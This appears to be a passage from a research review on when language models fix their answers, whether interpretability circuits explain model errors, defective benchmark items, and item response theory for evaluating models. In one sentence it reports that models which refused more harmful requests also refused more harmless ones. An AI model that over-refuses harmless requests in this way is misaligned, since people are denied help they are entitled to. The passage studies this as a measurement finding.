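If models settle on answers early only when questions are easy, they should rarely do so on hard benchmarks. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by making models answer before they began reasoning and again after every sentence of reasoning. Their hardest benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

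| Benchmark | Accuracy | Forced answer never changed | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% |

Answers were most stable on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark with the lowest accuracy. The model kept its first answer on 39.2% of the questions but got only 5.2% right, so it must have started with a wrong answer and kept it on at least 34% of all questions. A stable answer can therefore mean either that the model was right from the start or that it made no progress.

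The answer format also has a large effect. In Datta and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer throughout on 59% of multiple-choice questions but only 19% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. A first guess among four options is much more likely to match the final answer than a guess at a number. This may help explain why answers changed more on AIME, which has numerical answers, than on GPQA-Diamond. It cannot explain the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*, where both benchmarks had four options.

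In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence after which the model's confidence in its forced answer rises most. The position of that sentence depended more on the model than on the benchmark. Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. They contrast this with the difficulty effect that Boppana and colleagues found.

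But Scalena and colleagues had discarded all traces on which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or on which reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. This filter removes the easiest items from every benchmark, so an effect found mainly on easy items would largely disappear. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the sample towards problems on which reasoning helps.

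On the remaining items, the text before the jump in confidence clearly affected the answer. In AIME 2025 traces from gpt-oss-20b, altering a fifth of the numbers in that text left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after the jump. The later sentences often contained rechecks of the answer or doubts about it, but they had little effect on it.

Within single benchmarks, however, early answers became more common as problems got harder, so a model can evidently fix an answer without first establishing that it is right. This evidence comes from diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that the share of their responses in which the answer was fixed before the reasoning rose from 36% to 92% across the difficulty levels of MATH. On GSM8K, the share rose from 4.5% to 41% as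 the reference solutions became longer.

### What comparing individual items would add

Comparing problems from the same benchmark removes some of these confounds. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) chose 43 problems from the easiest level of MATH-500 and 43 from the hardest. For each trace, they counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the model's activations. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average was 155 on the easy problems and 285 on the hard ones. The model succeeded in 96% of its attempts at the easy problems and 48% of its attempts at the hard ones, so the difference does not depend on the model being unable to solve the hard problems.

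However, this comparison uses human difficulty labels, and a 48% average may combine problems the model always solves with problems it never solves. Longer traces also have more room to vary, which may explain some of the difference.

Researchers could instead group questions of the same type and format by the model's success rate on each one, including questions it always solves, and repeat the tests in every group. This would show whether a benchmark average combines items on which the model behaves differently. For example, the gradual rise in probe accuracy on GPQA-Diamond could mean that R1 settles on an answer gradually for every question, or that it settles immediately for some questions and late for others.

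Two MMLU questions from *Reasoning Theater* show how much items in one benchmark can differ. On a question about the term "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On a question about a line of Python code, R1 initially favoured the Python 2 answer but switched at step 38 after identifying that the question specified Python 3.

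Repeated attempts would also help separate lucky guesses from known answers, since a model guessing among four options will rarely succeed ten times in a row. They would also give a baseline success rate for each item, so researchers could express the effect of a planted error in logits and check whether the logistic scale explains the smaller effect on easy items.

Existing data may be enough for a rough version of this analysis. For example, researchers could group Du and colleagues' problems by success rate and check whether the unusual ranking of step types on GSM8K also appears on easy problems from their other benchmarks.

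## Whether findings hold on items the model fails

A study that uses correct-only filtering cannot show whether the mechanism it finds also operates on the items the model gets wrong. A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the mechanism was inactive, because the model can fail even when the mechanism operates as usual.

### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose that on solved items a mechanism raises the logit of the right answer by 4 relative to a wrong one, and the rest of the network lowers it by 2, so the right answer's logit ends up 2 higher. The table lists four ways the model could fail on another item, with invented contributions for each.

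| Explanation | Mechanism | Rest of network | What a researcher would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is absent | 0 | −2 | Switching it off changes nothing |
| It is engaged but too weak | +1 | −2 | Switching it off makes the right answer lose by more, and amplifying its output corrects the answer |
| Another mechanism overrides it | +4 | −5 | It contributes as much as on solved items, and switching off the competing components corrects the answer |
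| It works, but a different step fails | −4 | −2 | Its output is right for the input it receives, and repairing the faulty step corrects the answer |

In the last row, the mechanism might copy whichever name an earlier step marked, and that step marked the wrong one. The mechanism works exactly as it does on solved items, but a researcher who looks only at logits will see it raising the logit of the wrong answer.

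Written solutions sometimes show this kind of failure directly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead.

The pattern of wrong answers can also indicate why a model fails. With two candidate names, a model that can't tell which is correct should be right about half the time, so accuracy well below 50% suggests that something is promoting the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines such a dip during training, when some attention heads already copy the repeated name but the mechanism that later suppresses it has not developed. Replacing the output of these heads improved performance, and changing the name at their source changed the name they promoted.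 The same failure can therefore involve both a missing mechanism and an active one.

### Scoring circuits on the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They gave each prompt a fixed set of candidate answers and treated the one with the highest logit as the choice. They then ran the circuit with the rest of the network disabled, and calculated two figures:

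- Correct agreement is the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice.
- Error agreement is the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

Disabling the rest of the network means replacing its activations. Mean ablation replaces them with averages over reference prompts, resample ablation with activations from another prompt, and optimal ablation with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

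On the two-names task, they compared the manual circuit for GPT-2 small with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG ranks connections by their estimated effect, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three objectives measured how closely a circuit matched the model's full output, not whether it gave the right answer, so they did not explicitly favour items the model gets right.

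| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean | Error agreement, mean | Correct agreement, resample | Error agreement, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under optimal ablation, error agreement was between 8% and 44%. Low error agreement would not have been apparent from the usual faithfulness score, which was 0.956 for the manual circuit under mean ablation, where 1 means that the circuit's average logit difference equals the full model's. It would not have been apparent from overall agreement either, because GPT-2 small rarely fails on this task. A circuit that matched 99.5% of the model's successes and none of its errors would still agree with the model on 98.6% of all prompts.

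This task has only two candidate answers, so whenever the circuit does not reproduce the model's error, it gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit therefore solves about 85% of the prompts that the full model fails. The mechanism found on successes can evidently solve most of these prompts, and something outside it causes the failure.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gap in agreement between successes and errors arises because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. They paired each error with a success on which the model's two leading candidates were about equally far apart. On the two-names task, the gap remained for all four circuits and all three kinds of ablation. For the manual circuit under mean ablation, agreement was 94.9% on the matched successes and 14.8% on the errors.

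The results on other tasks were less uniform. In one task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. The model fails on 35% of test prompts. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 77.1% of successes and 35.8% of errors, but the EAP-IG circuit matched slightly more errors (69.4%) than successes (65.6%).

Zhang and colleagues also tested six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covering school science questions and subtraction. For Gemma-2-2B on the harder set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched the model on 80.3% of successes but only 54.4% of errors, so the gap is not due only to errors being rare. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, comparing successes and errors that were similarly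 close calls reversed the gap in one circuit, which matched 46.7% of successes and 54.9% of errors. The claim that circuits explain successes but not errors is well supported for the two-names task but only sometimes true elsewhere.

Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's circuit search on the two-names task raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using equal numbers of errors and successes gave similar results (44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct answers).

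### What the omitted heads did

To find out what the manual circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that reproduced more errors when restored, and penalized the loss of successes. The final extension uses 63 rules to restore heads at particular positions in the sentence. On a separate test set with 225 errors, it raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions with the same structure reached 17 to 41% error agreement, with a median of 29%, so restoring more of the network helps somewhat by itself, but the choice of heads matters more. Biasing the output towards the repeated name reached only 20.4% error agreement at the same correct agreement.

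The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to two kinds of omitted computation.

Some of the restored heads read the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model predicts "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Information about the object changes the signal from the manual circuit's inhibition heads, which steer copying away from the repeated name, and the copying heads then attend to the wrong name. Patching this altered signal into the manual circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information about the object with that of a neutral word, "snack", corrected 107 of them. Holding the inhibition signal at its earlier value during this replacement undid 68 of those corrections, so most of the object's influence passes through the inhibition heads.

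Five heads in the first layer change the internal representation of the right name instead. As a result, some copying heads retrieve that name less strongly, while heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to retrieve it more strongly. Patching in this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

In most of these failures, the copying heads respond to a faulty signal rather than being absent or weak. A correct account of the model's successes would predict the same response to that signal. The manual circuit omits the cause, which is an influence on the inhibition step. An override can also be hard to distinguish from a faulty step, since one component can override another by changing its input.

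The account leaves a quarter of the 225 errors unexplained, and the extension activates about 62 additional head outputs per prompt, compared with 26 in the original circuit. On another 5,200 prompts, the extension lowered correct agreement by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the search was meant to allow.

Researchers have a reasonable case for leaving such errors out. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that circuit studies are meaningful only for behaviour that a model shows reliably, and they study each model only on tasks where its accuracy is reasonable. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small finds the right name may prefer a circuit of 26 heads to one more than three times as large that explains an extra 0.5% of prompts, but the smaller circuit is of little use for predicting when the model will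 fail.

### Arithmetic circuits on solved and failed problems

Studying failures is harder when the model fails most of the time. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer, usually measure support for the right answer. When the model answers incorrectly, these methods identify the parts that would have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the actual one. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only the model's own answers.

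One study tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

The method pairs each prompt x, such as "44 + 22 =", with a version x′ in which every plus is a minus and vice versa. If the model answers ŷ to the original and ŷ′ to the flipped version, its preference when reading a prompt z is

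m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

Neither answer has to be right. de Varda and colleagues rescale the preference to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one. For each unit in the feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time, they estimate how much the preference would change if the unit's activation came from the original prompt. This estimate, the unit's score, is the difference in the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient of the preference. The 1% of units with the highest average scores on digit problems form the numeric circuit. An item's loading is the sum of its scores on those units and measures how strongly the item engages the circuit.

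Problems written in words generally had higher loadings when the models solved them than when they failed. In English, the correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of 13 models, with a median of 0.38. Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings and better at high loadings, where the models could still fail. The numeric circuit therefore seems to be hardly engaged in some failures and engaged in others. For the failures where it is engaged, loading alone cannot show whether the circuit was too weak, the circuit was overridden, or a different step failed.

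Because attribution only approximates an intervention, de Varda and colleagues also patched the numeric circuit directly. They copied its activations from the original prompt into a run on the flipped prompt and measured how much of the original preference this restored. The share restored correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlation was much stronger than when they patched random units. But longer numbers and more terms could both make a problem harder and reduce its loading, so the correlation does not prove that low engagement causes the failures.

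The most direct comparison of successes with failures is a control that de Varda and colleagues ran on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They built one numeric circuit from 1,600 digit problems that the model solved and another from 400 that it failed, then correlated each circuit's loadings with correctness on problems written in words.

| Format of the test problems | Circuit from solved problems | Circuit from failed problems |
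|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Italian | 0.38 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness, and one of 0.10 for about 1%. The units that produce wrong answers to digit problems are thus poor predictors of which problems written in words the model will solve. The contrast suggests that the model processes solved and failed problems differently, but it could have two other causes. With a quarter as many problems, the averages behind the failed-problem circuit have about twice the standard error, so more of its units may be there by chance. Building a circuit from 400 solved problems would show how much this matters. The failures may also have many different causes, so that their average does not describe any single mechanism.

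A further test indicates that success matters more than format. When de Varda and colleagues built a circuit in each format from problems with an 80% success rate, every circuit predicted correctness in every format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. For example, the Italian circuit predicted which digit problems the model would solve.

### Circuits that vary from prompt to prompt

The items a model solves may also be of a different type from those it fails. If a model adds numbers of equal length well and numbers of unequal length badly, keeping only the items it answers correctly leaves mostly equal-length problems, and the circuit found on them may describe only that part of the task.

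Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied this in Gemma-2-2b, using addition problems whose two numbers each had one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun measured how much removing each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections changed performance, ranked the connections by this change, and correlated the rankings between combinations.

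When combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 were treated as sharing a circuit, they fell into about five families: numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Accuracy dropped sharply between some neighbouring combinations in different families, such as six plus six digits and six plus seven. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, even though addition gives the same result in either order.

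However, the number of families depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 produced only one family, and as the threshold approached 1, every combination became its own family. The same data could therefore support the claim that Gemma has either one addition circuit or dozens. Failures may also lower the correlations by themselves, because removing a connection changes little when the model rarely succeeds, so noise affects the ranking more.

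Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They work backwards from the output to identify the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. On the two-names task, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups, depending on whether the person receiving the object was named first or second. One of the main copying heads was active in both groups but responded to different signals in each. When the recipient was named second, several earlier heads marked that name as the second item of a pair, and the copying head used this mark. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

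Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their groups don't show what happens in failures. But the variation they found among successes could confound any comparison with failures. If GPT-2 small made most of its errors on sentences with one order of names, a difference between the circuits for successes and errors might reflect only the order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports similar variation between sentence templates in a grammar task, and concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

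Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit that retrieved the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth.

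A circuit found on a mix of different items can still score well. When Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with the object-retrieval task, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on object retrieval. Separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks but did badly on each other's. Only 28% of the combined circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits. A circuit found on a mixture of successes and failures could likewise combine two mechanisms and still score well on both.

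Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections but largely worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups was enough to recover at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency produced different circuits. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small models that used separate components for two rules. Finding different components for solved and failed items is therefore not enough to show that the model uses different mechanisms. Researchers also need to run each circuit on the other set of items.

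Finding the same components in solved and failed items is not conclusive either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for individual examples of six tasks. With EAP-IG, a typical example's circuit shared 89% of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the circuit for the whole task. But the same components appeared in other tasks, and disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. When the components were individual neurons, the overlap within a task was only 4%. A researcher could therefore find that failed items use nearly the same circuit as solved ones, or a nearly unrelated one, depending on the size of the components compared.

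### Defective items among those never solved

All these comparisons assume that an answer marked wrong is wrong. That assumption is safe for the two-names and arithmetic tasks, where a program generates the right answers. Benchmarks written by people contain mistakes, and these are concentrated among the items that strong models never solve. If the answer key is wrong and the model is right, the mechanism has worked, and the item should be counted as a success.

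Items without a recorded success are a mixed group in other ways too. Some are beyond the model's ability. Others have a low but nonzero success rate, like many of the problems that Chakma and colleagues' model solved only in later attempts. On some, a token limit cuts off the reasoning before the model answers.

Ansari and colleagues examined 250 physics questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all of them according to the benchmarks' own graders. They ran the model on all 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that need no image and on the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions. The model had up to five attempts at each question, and they reviewed only those it failed every time. For the other two benchmarks, they drew 100 text-only questions at random and allowed one attempt at each.

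| Benchmark | Attempts | Questions failed | Defective question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | up to 5 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | up to 5 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 1 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 4.8% of the failures were classed as model errors. Among the 154 questions that the model failed five times, the share was 7%. One defective question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving distance or timing data. Another had an arithmetic error in its answer key, which gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the same quantity appeared in the key as √6P/18.

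These figures probably understate the model's own errors, because reviewers classed a case as a benchmark error whenever the question or answer key was defective, even if the model had also made a mistake. Two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions they both saw, and a third review decided those cases.

The share of failures that come from defective items also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose 10 of 100 items are defective and always count as failures. A model that solves 30% of the sound items fails 63 of them, so defective items make up 14% of its failures. A model that solves 95% fails only four or five sound items, so defective items make up about 69%. Researchers who study small models on simple benchmarks can therefore expect most failures to be genuine. With a leading model, most failures can instead come from defective items, as when Ansari and colleagues traced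 95% of failures to questions, keys and graders.

Programming benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. The audit included tasks that o3 solved in only some runs, so some of the flawed tasks may well have intermediate success rates.

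Defects can also create false successes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers reviewing a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, judged 249 of its 731 tasks broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. Even when a pass is valid, the model may have remembered the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the task never mentioned but a later version of the software included, so it had probably recalled the change from its training data.

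## What item response theory says about informative items

A success rate depends on both the test-taker and the item. A student who answers a question correctly half the time may be a weak student with an easy question or a strong student with a hard one. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind many large educational tests, estimates ability and difficulty separately. It is also the source of the best-known argument for choosing items with success rates near 50%. That argument is about how precisely such items measure ability, not how test-takers arrive at their answers.

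### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability P of a correct answer follows from the difference:

log(P/(1−P)) = θ − b.

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

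log(P/(1−P)) = a(θ − b).

Discrimination (a) is how sharply success rises with ability. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. Researchers estimate ability, difficulty and discrimination together from a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they often set the test-takers' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

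*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treated 192 language models as test-takers and the prompts of eight safety benchmarks as items, with safe responses counted as correct. The paper's tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption that all items discriminate equally for each of the eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

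### Why a 50% item tells most about ability

The Fisher information of an item measures how much one answer narrows down a test-taker's ability:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1−P)].

The numerator grows with how fast success changes as ability changes, and the denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1−P), so

I(θ) = a²P(1−P).

For a given discrimination, an item's information is largest when the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

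Suppose a test-taker with an ability of 0 attempts three items, each with a discrimination of 1. The last two columns show how strongly each answer would favour one guess about the test-taker's ability, 0.5 or −0.5, over the other.

| Difficulty | Success rate | Information | Right answer favours 0.5 by | Wrong answer favours −0.5 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.94 | 95% | 0.0475 | 1.05 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
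| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.65 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 |
| 2.94 | 5% | 0.0475 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

Failing the easy item is stronger evidence than failing the middle one, but it happens only once in twenty attempts, and the other nineteen, all successes, provide almost no evidence. The three items together give a standard error of about 1.7, whereas three items with a 50% success rate would give about 1.15.

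Researchers who select items by success rate alone ignore discrimination, which can outweigh the success rate. An item with a discrimination of 2.5 that the test-taker solves 95% of the time has an information of 0.30, more than the item in the table with a 50% success rate.

Guessing moves the peak upwards. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak test-taker answers correctly:

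P = c + (1−c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b))).

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give its information as

I(θ) = a²(P−c)²(1−P) / [(1−c)²P].

Information peaks where its derivative is zero, at P = (1 + √(1+8c))/4. With four answer options and c = 0.25, the peak is at 68%, with information of about 0.15a² instead of 0.25a². An item at 30% has only 0.01a², less than a quarter of the information of an item at 95%, because most of the correct answers are guesses. On four-option questions, the equivalent of a 25 to 75% band is about 44 to 81%.

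These results justify using intermediate items to measure a test-taker's ability precisely, assuming that all items measure ability on the same scale. They do not show that the test-taker solves easy and hard items the same way, because the derivation uses only the curve that links ability to success. A language model that recalls answers to easy items and calculates answers to hard ones could have the same curve as a model that calculates them all.

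### Testing the assumptions

The common scale rests on three assumptions: the items measure one ability, answers are independent once ability is known, and the item parameters are the same for all test-takers.

Researchers usually check for a single ability with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that reproduce the correlations in the data. To choose the number of factors, they can use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the abilities of 134 models on the eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 (a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below about 0.08). Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.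 A single safety score would be misleading here, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

One factor tends to dominate on capability benchmarks. It explained 75% of the variance across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although parallel analysis in the latter supported up to three factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) settled on five factors. How well one factor fits also varies within a benchmark. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to each MMLU subject, using records from 6,544 model entries, and separately checked how well one factor reproduced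 the correlations between items. Average discrepancies below about 0.08 usually count as acceptable, and they found 0.070 in high-school psychology and 0.188 in abstract algebra.

With few models, a failure to find several abilities may only reflect a weak statistical test. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) had 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so they simulated data of the same size to learn what their tests could detect. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the real answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulations with only one ability. The same test detected separate subject abilities in 79% of simulations when those abilities correlated at 0.8, but in only about a third when they correlated at 0.9. Another test did find a departure from a single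 ability. The models' rankings in different subjects had a median correlation of 0.43, well below the 0.68 expected with one ability.

Even a perfect one-factor fit would describe how models differ, not what happens inside them. If larger models are better at both recall and calculation, recall items and calculation items can load on the same factor even though each model solves the two kinds of item in different ways.

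Local independence means that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Including the same question twice would violate it, and the formula would then count that question's information twice. The usual test, Yen's Q3, takes the differences between observed and predicted answers and correlates them for each pair of items. A common rule of thumb flags correlations above 0.2 in absolute value. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) found two such pairs in a student test, at 0.24 and −0.23. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) found more violations in simulated data with two abilities than with one, so a high Q3 can also indicate a second ability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the test to the criteria of grading rubrics, treating a language model's rollouts as the test-takers, and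 derives the cut-off from simulations in which independence holds.

The third assumption, invariance, fails when an item is unexpectedly hard for one group. Researchers use stable "anchor" items to put two groups on the same scale, then check whether the difficulty of the remaining items shifts. Dhar and colleagues used this method to compare translations of the same questions, with about 100 language models as test-takers. They traced the instability to particular items that became easier or harder in translation rather than to a shift across a whole language. On grade-school mathematics in 11 languages, the rankings of items by difficulty agreed moderately (a concordance of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the rankings by discrimination agreed much less (0.19). By contrast, *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language.

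Invariance can also fail between individual models. Under the two-parameter model, a more able test-taker has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers but disagreed on 2,158 items. Some disagreement is expected by chance, so the results on a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles are more convincing evidence. One model solved all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse, so no single difficulty for each item can fit both models' results.

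Luo and colleagues described such differences using Jeon and colleagues' 2021 extension of the Rasch model. The extension adds a term that lets each model do better or worse on particular items than its overall performance predicts. In a subset of 100 models, this term improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials, even after Luo and colleagues had accounted for the task and the correct answer.

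### Test-takers who use different strategies

Some psychometricians have built models for tests on which people solve the same items in different ways. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, a report that became a journal article in 1990, give the example of deciding whether two drawings could show the same object after a rotation. Some people turn the object in their minds, which becomes harder as the angle grows. Others compare features one by one, which becomes harder as the number of features grows. A Rasch model holds within each group, with its own abilities and difficulties, and the probability of a set of answers x is the average over strategies,

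P(x) = Σ πₖPₖ(x),

where πₖ is the share of people who use strategy k and Pₖ(x) is the probability of x among them.

Their hypothetical test has three items, and the one with the largest rotation has the fewest features to compare. They assume that three-quarters of people use rotation. Under their assumptions, someone who fails only the item with the smallest rotation has a 72% probability of comparing features, while someone who fails only the item with the largest rotation has about a 98% probability of using rotation. Both people solve two items out of three, so an ordinary Rasch model would assign them the same ability.

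A good fit is weak evidence that everyone uses the same strategy. In a second example, Mislevy and Verhelst simulated answers to four items from 1,000 people who followed the Rasch model and 200 who guessed at random. An ordinary Rasch model still fitted acceptably (chi-square 7.16, 8 degrees of freedom), although the guessers made the items look more alike in difficulty than they were. A model that mixed the two groups fitted almost perfectly and recovered the true difficulties closely. Mislevy and Verhelst note that test designers normally try to minimize differences between strategies, because these make the total score less reliable. To separate strategies, they recommend more items, including some that are hard under one strategy and easy under another, or richer data such as response times and which wrong answers people choose. Researchers who study language models can also use traces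 and activations.

The mixture model assumes that each person keeps to one strategy throughout. Mislevy and Verhelst consider this assumption undesirable for many problems. Galyardt's *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (2012) cites Robert Siegler's finding that 99% of students used more than one strategy for addition, such as memory and counting. Rijkes and Kelderman's *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes* develops a Rasch-type model for such switching and illustrates it with 484 Dutch children who solved balance-beam problems. Their case is closest to the question about easy and hard items, since a single language model may also recall one answer and calculate another.

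Mark Wilson's Saltus model of 1989, named after the Latin for "leap", deals with development in stages. As Mislevy and Wilson (1992), in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a Psychometric Model of Discontinuous Development*, explain, standard models can accommodate learning only if performance improves smoothly and by the same amount on all items, on a suitable scale. Wilson's model adds a shift τ that depends on the person's stage and the type of item:

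log(P/(1−P)) = θ − b + τ.

If τ is 0 for people at the higher stage and −3 for people at the lower stage, then when higher-stage people solve an item half the time, equally able lower-stage people solve it only 5% of the time.

An item can also be harder for a more able group. *The Saltus Model*, a short guide prepared with Wilson's help, shows four such items, where the more able group's extra knowledge led them to an incorrect strategy. A language model's accuracy can similarly dip during training, as it did on the two-names task.

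### Factors that only reflect difficulty

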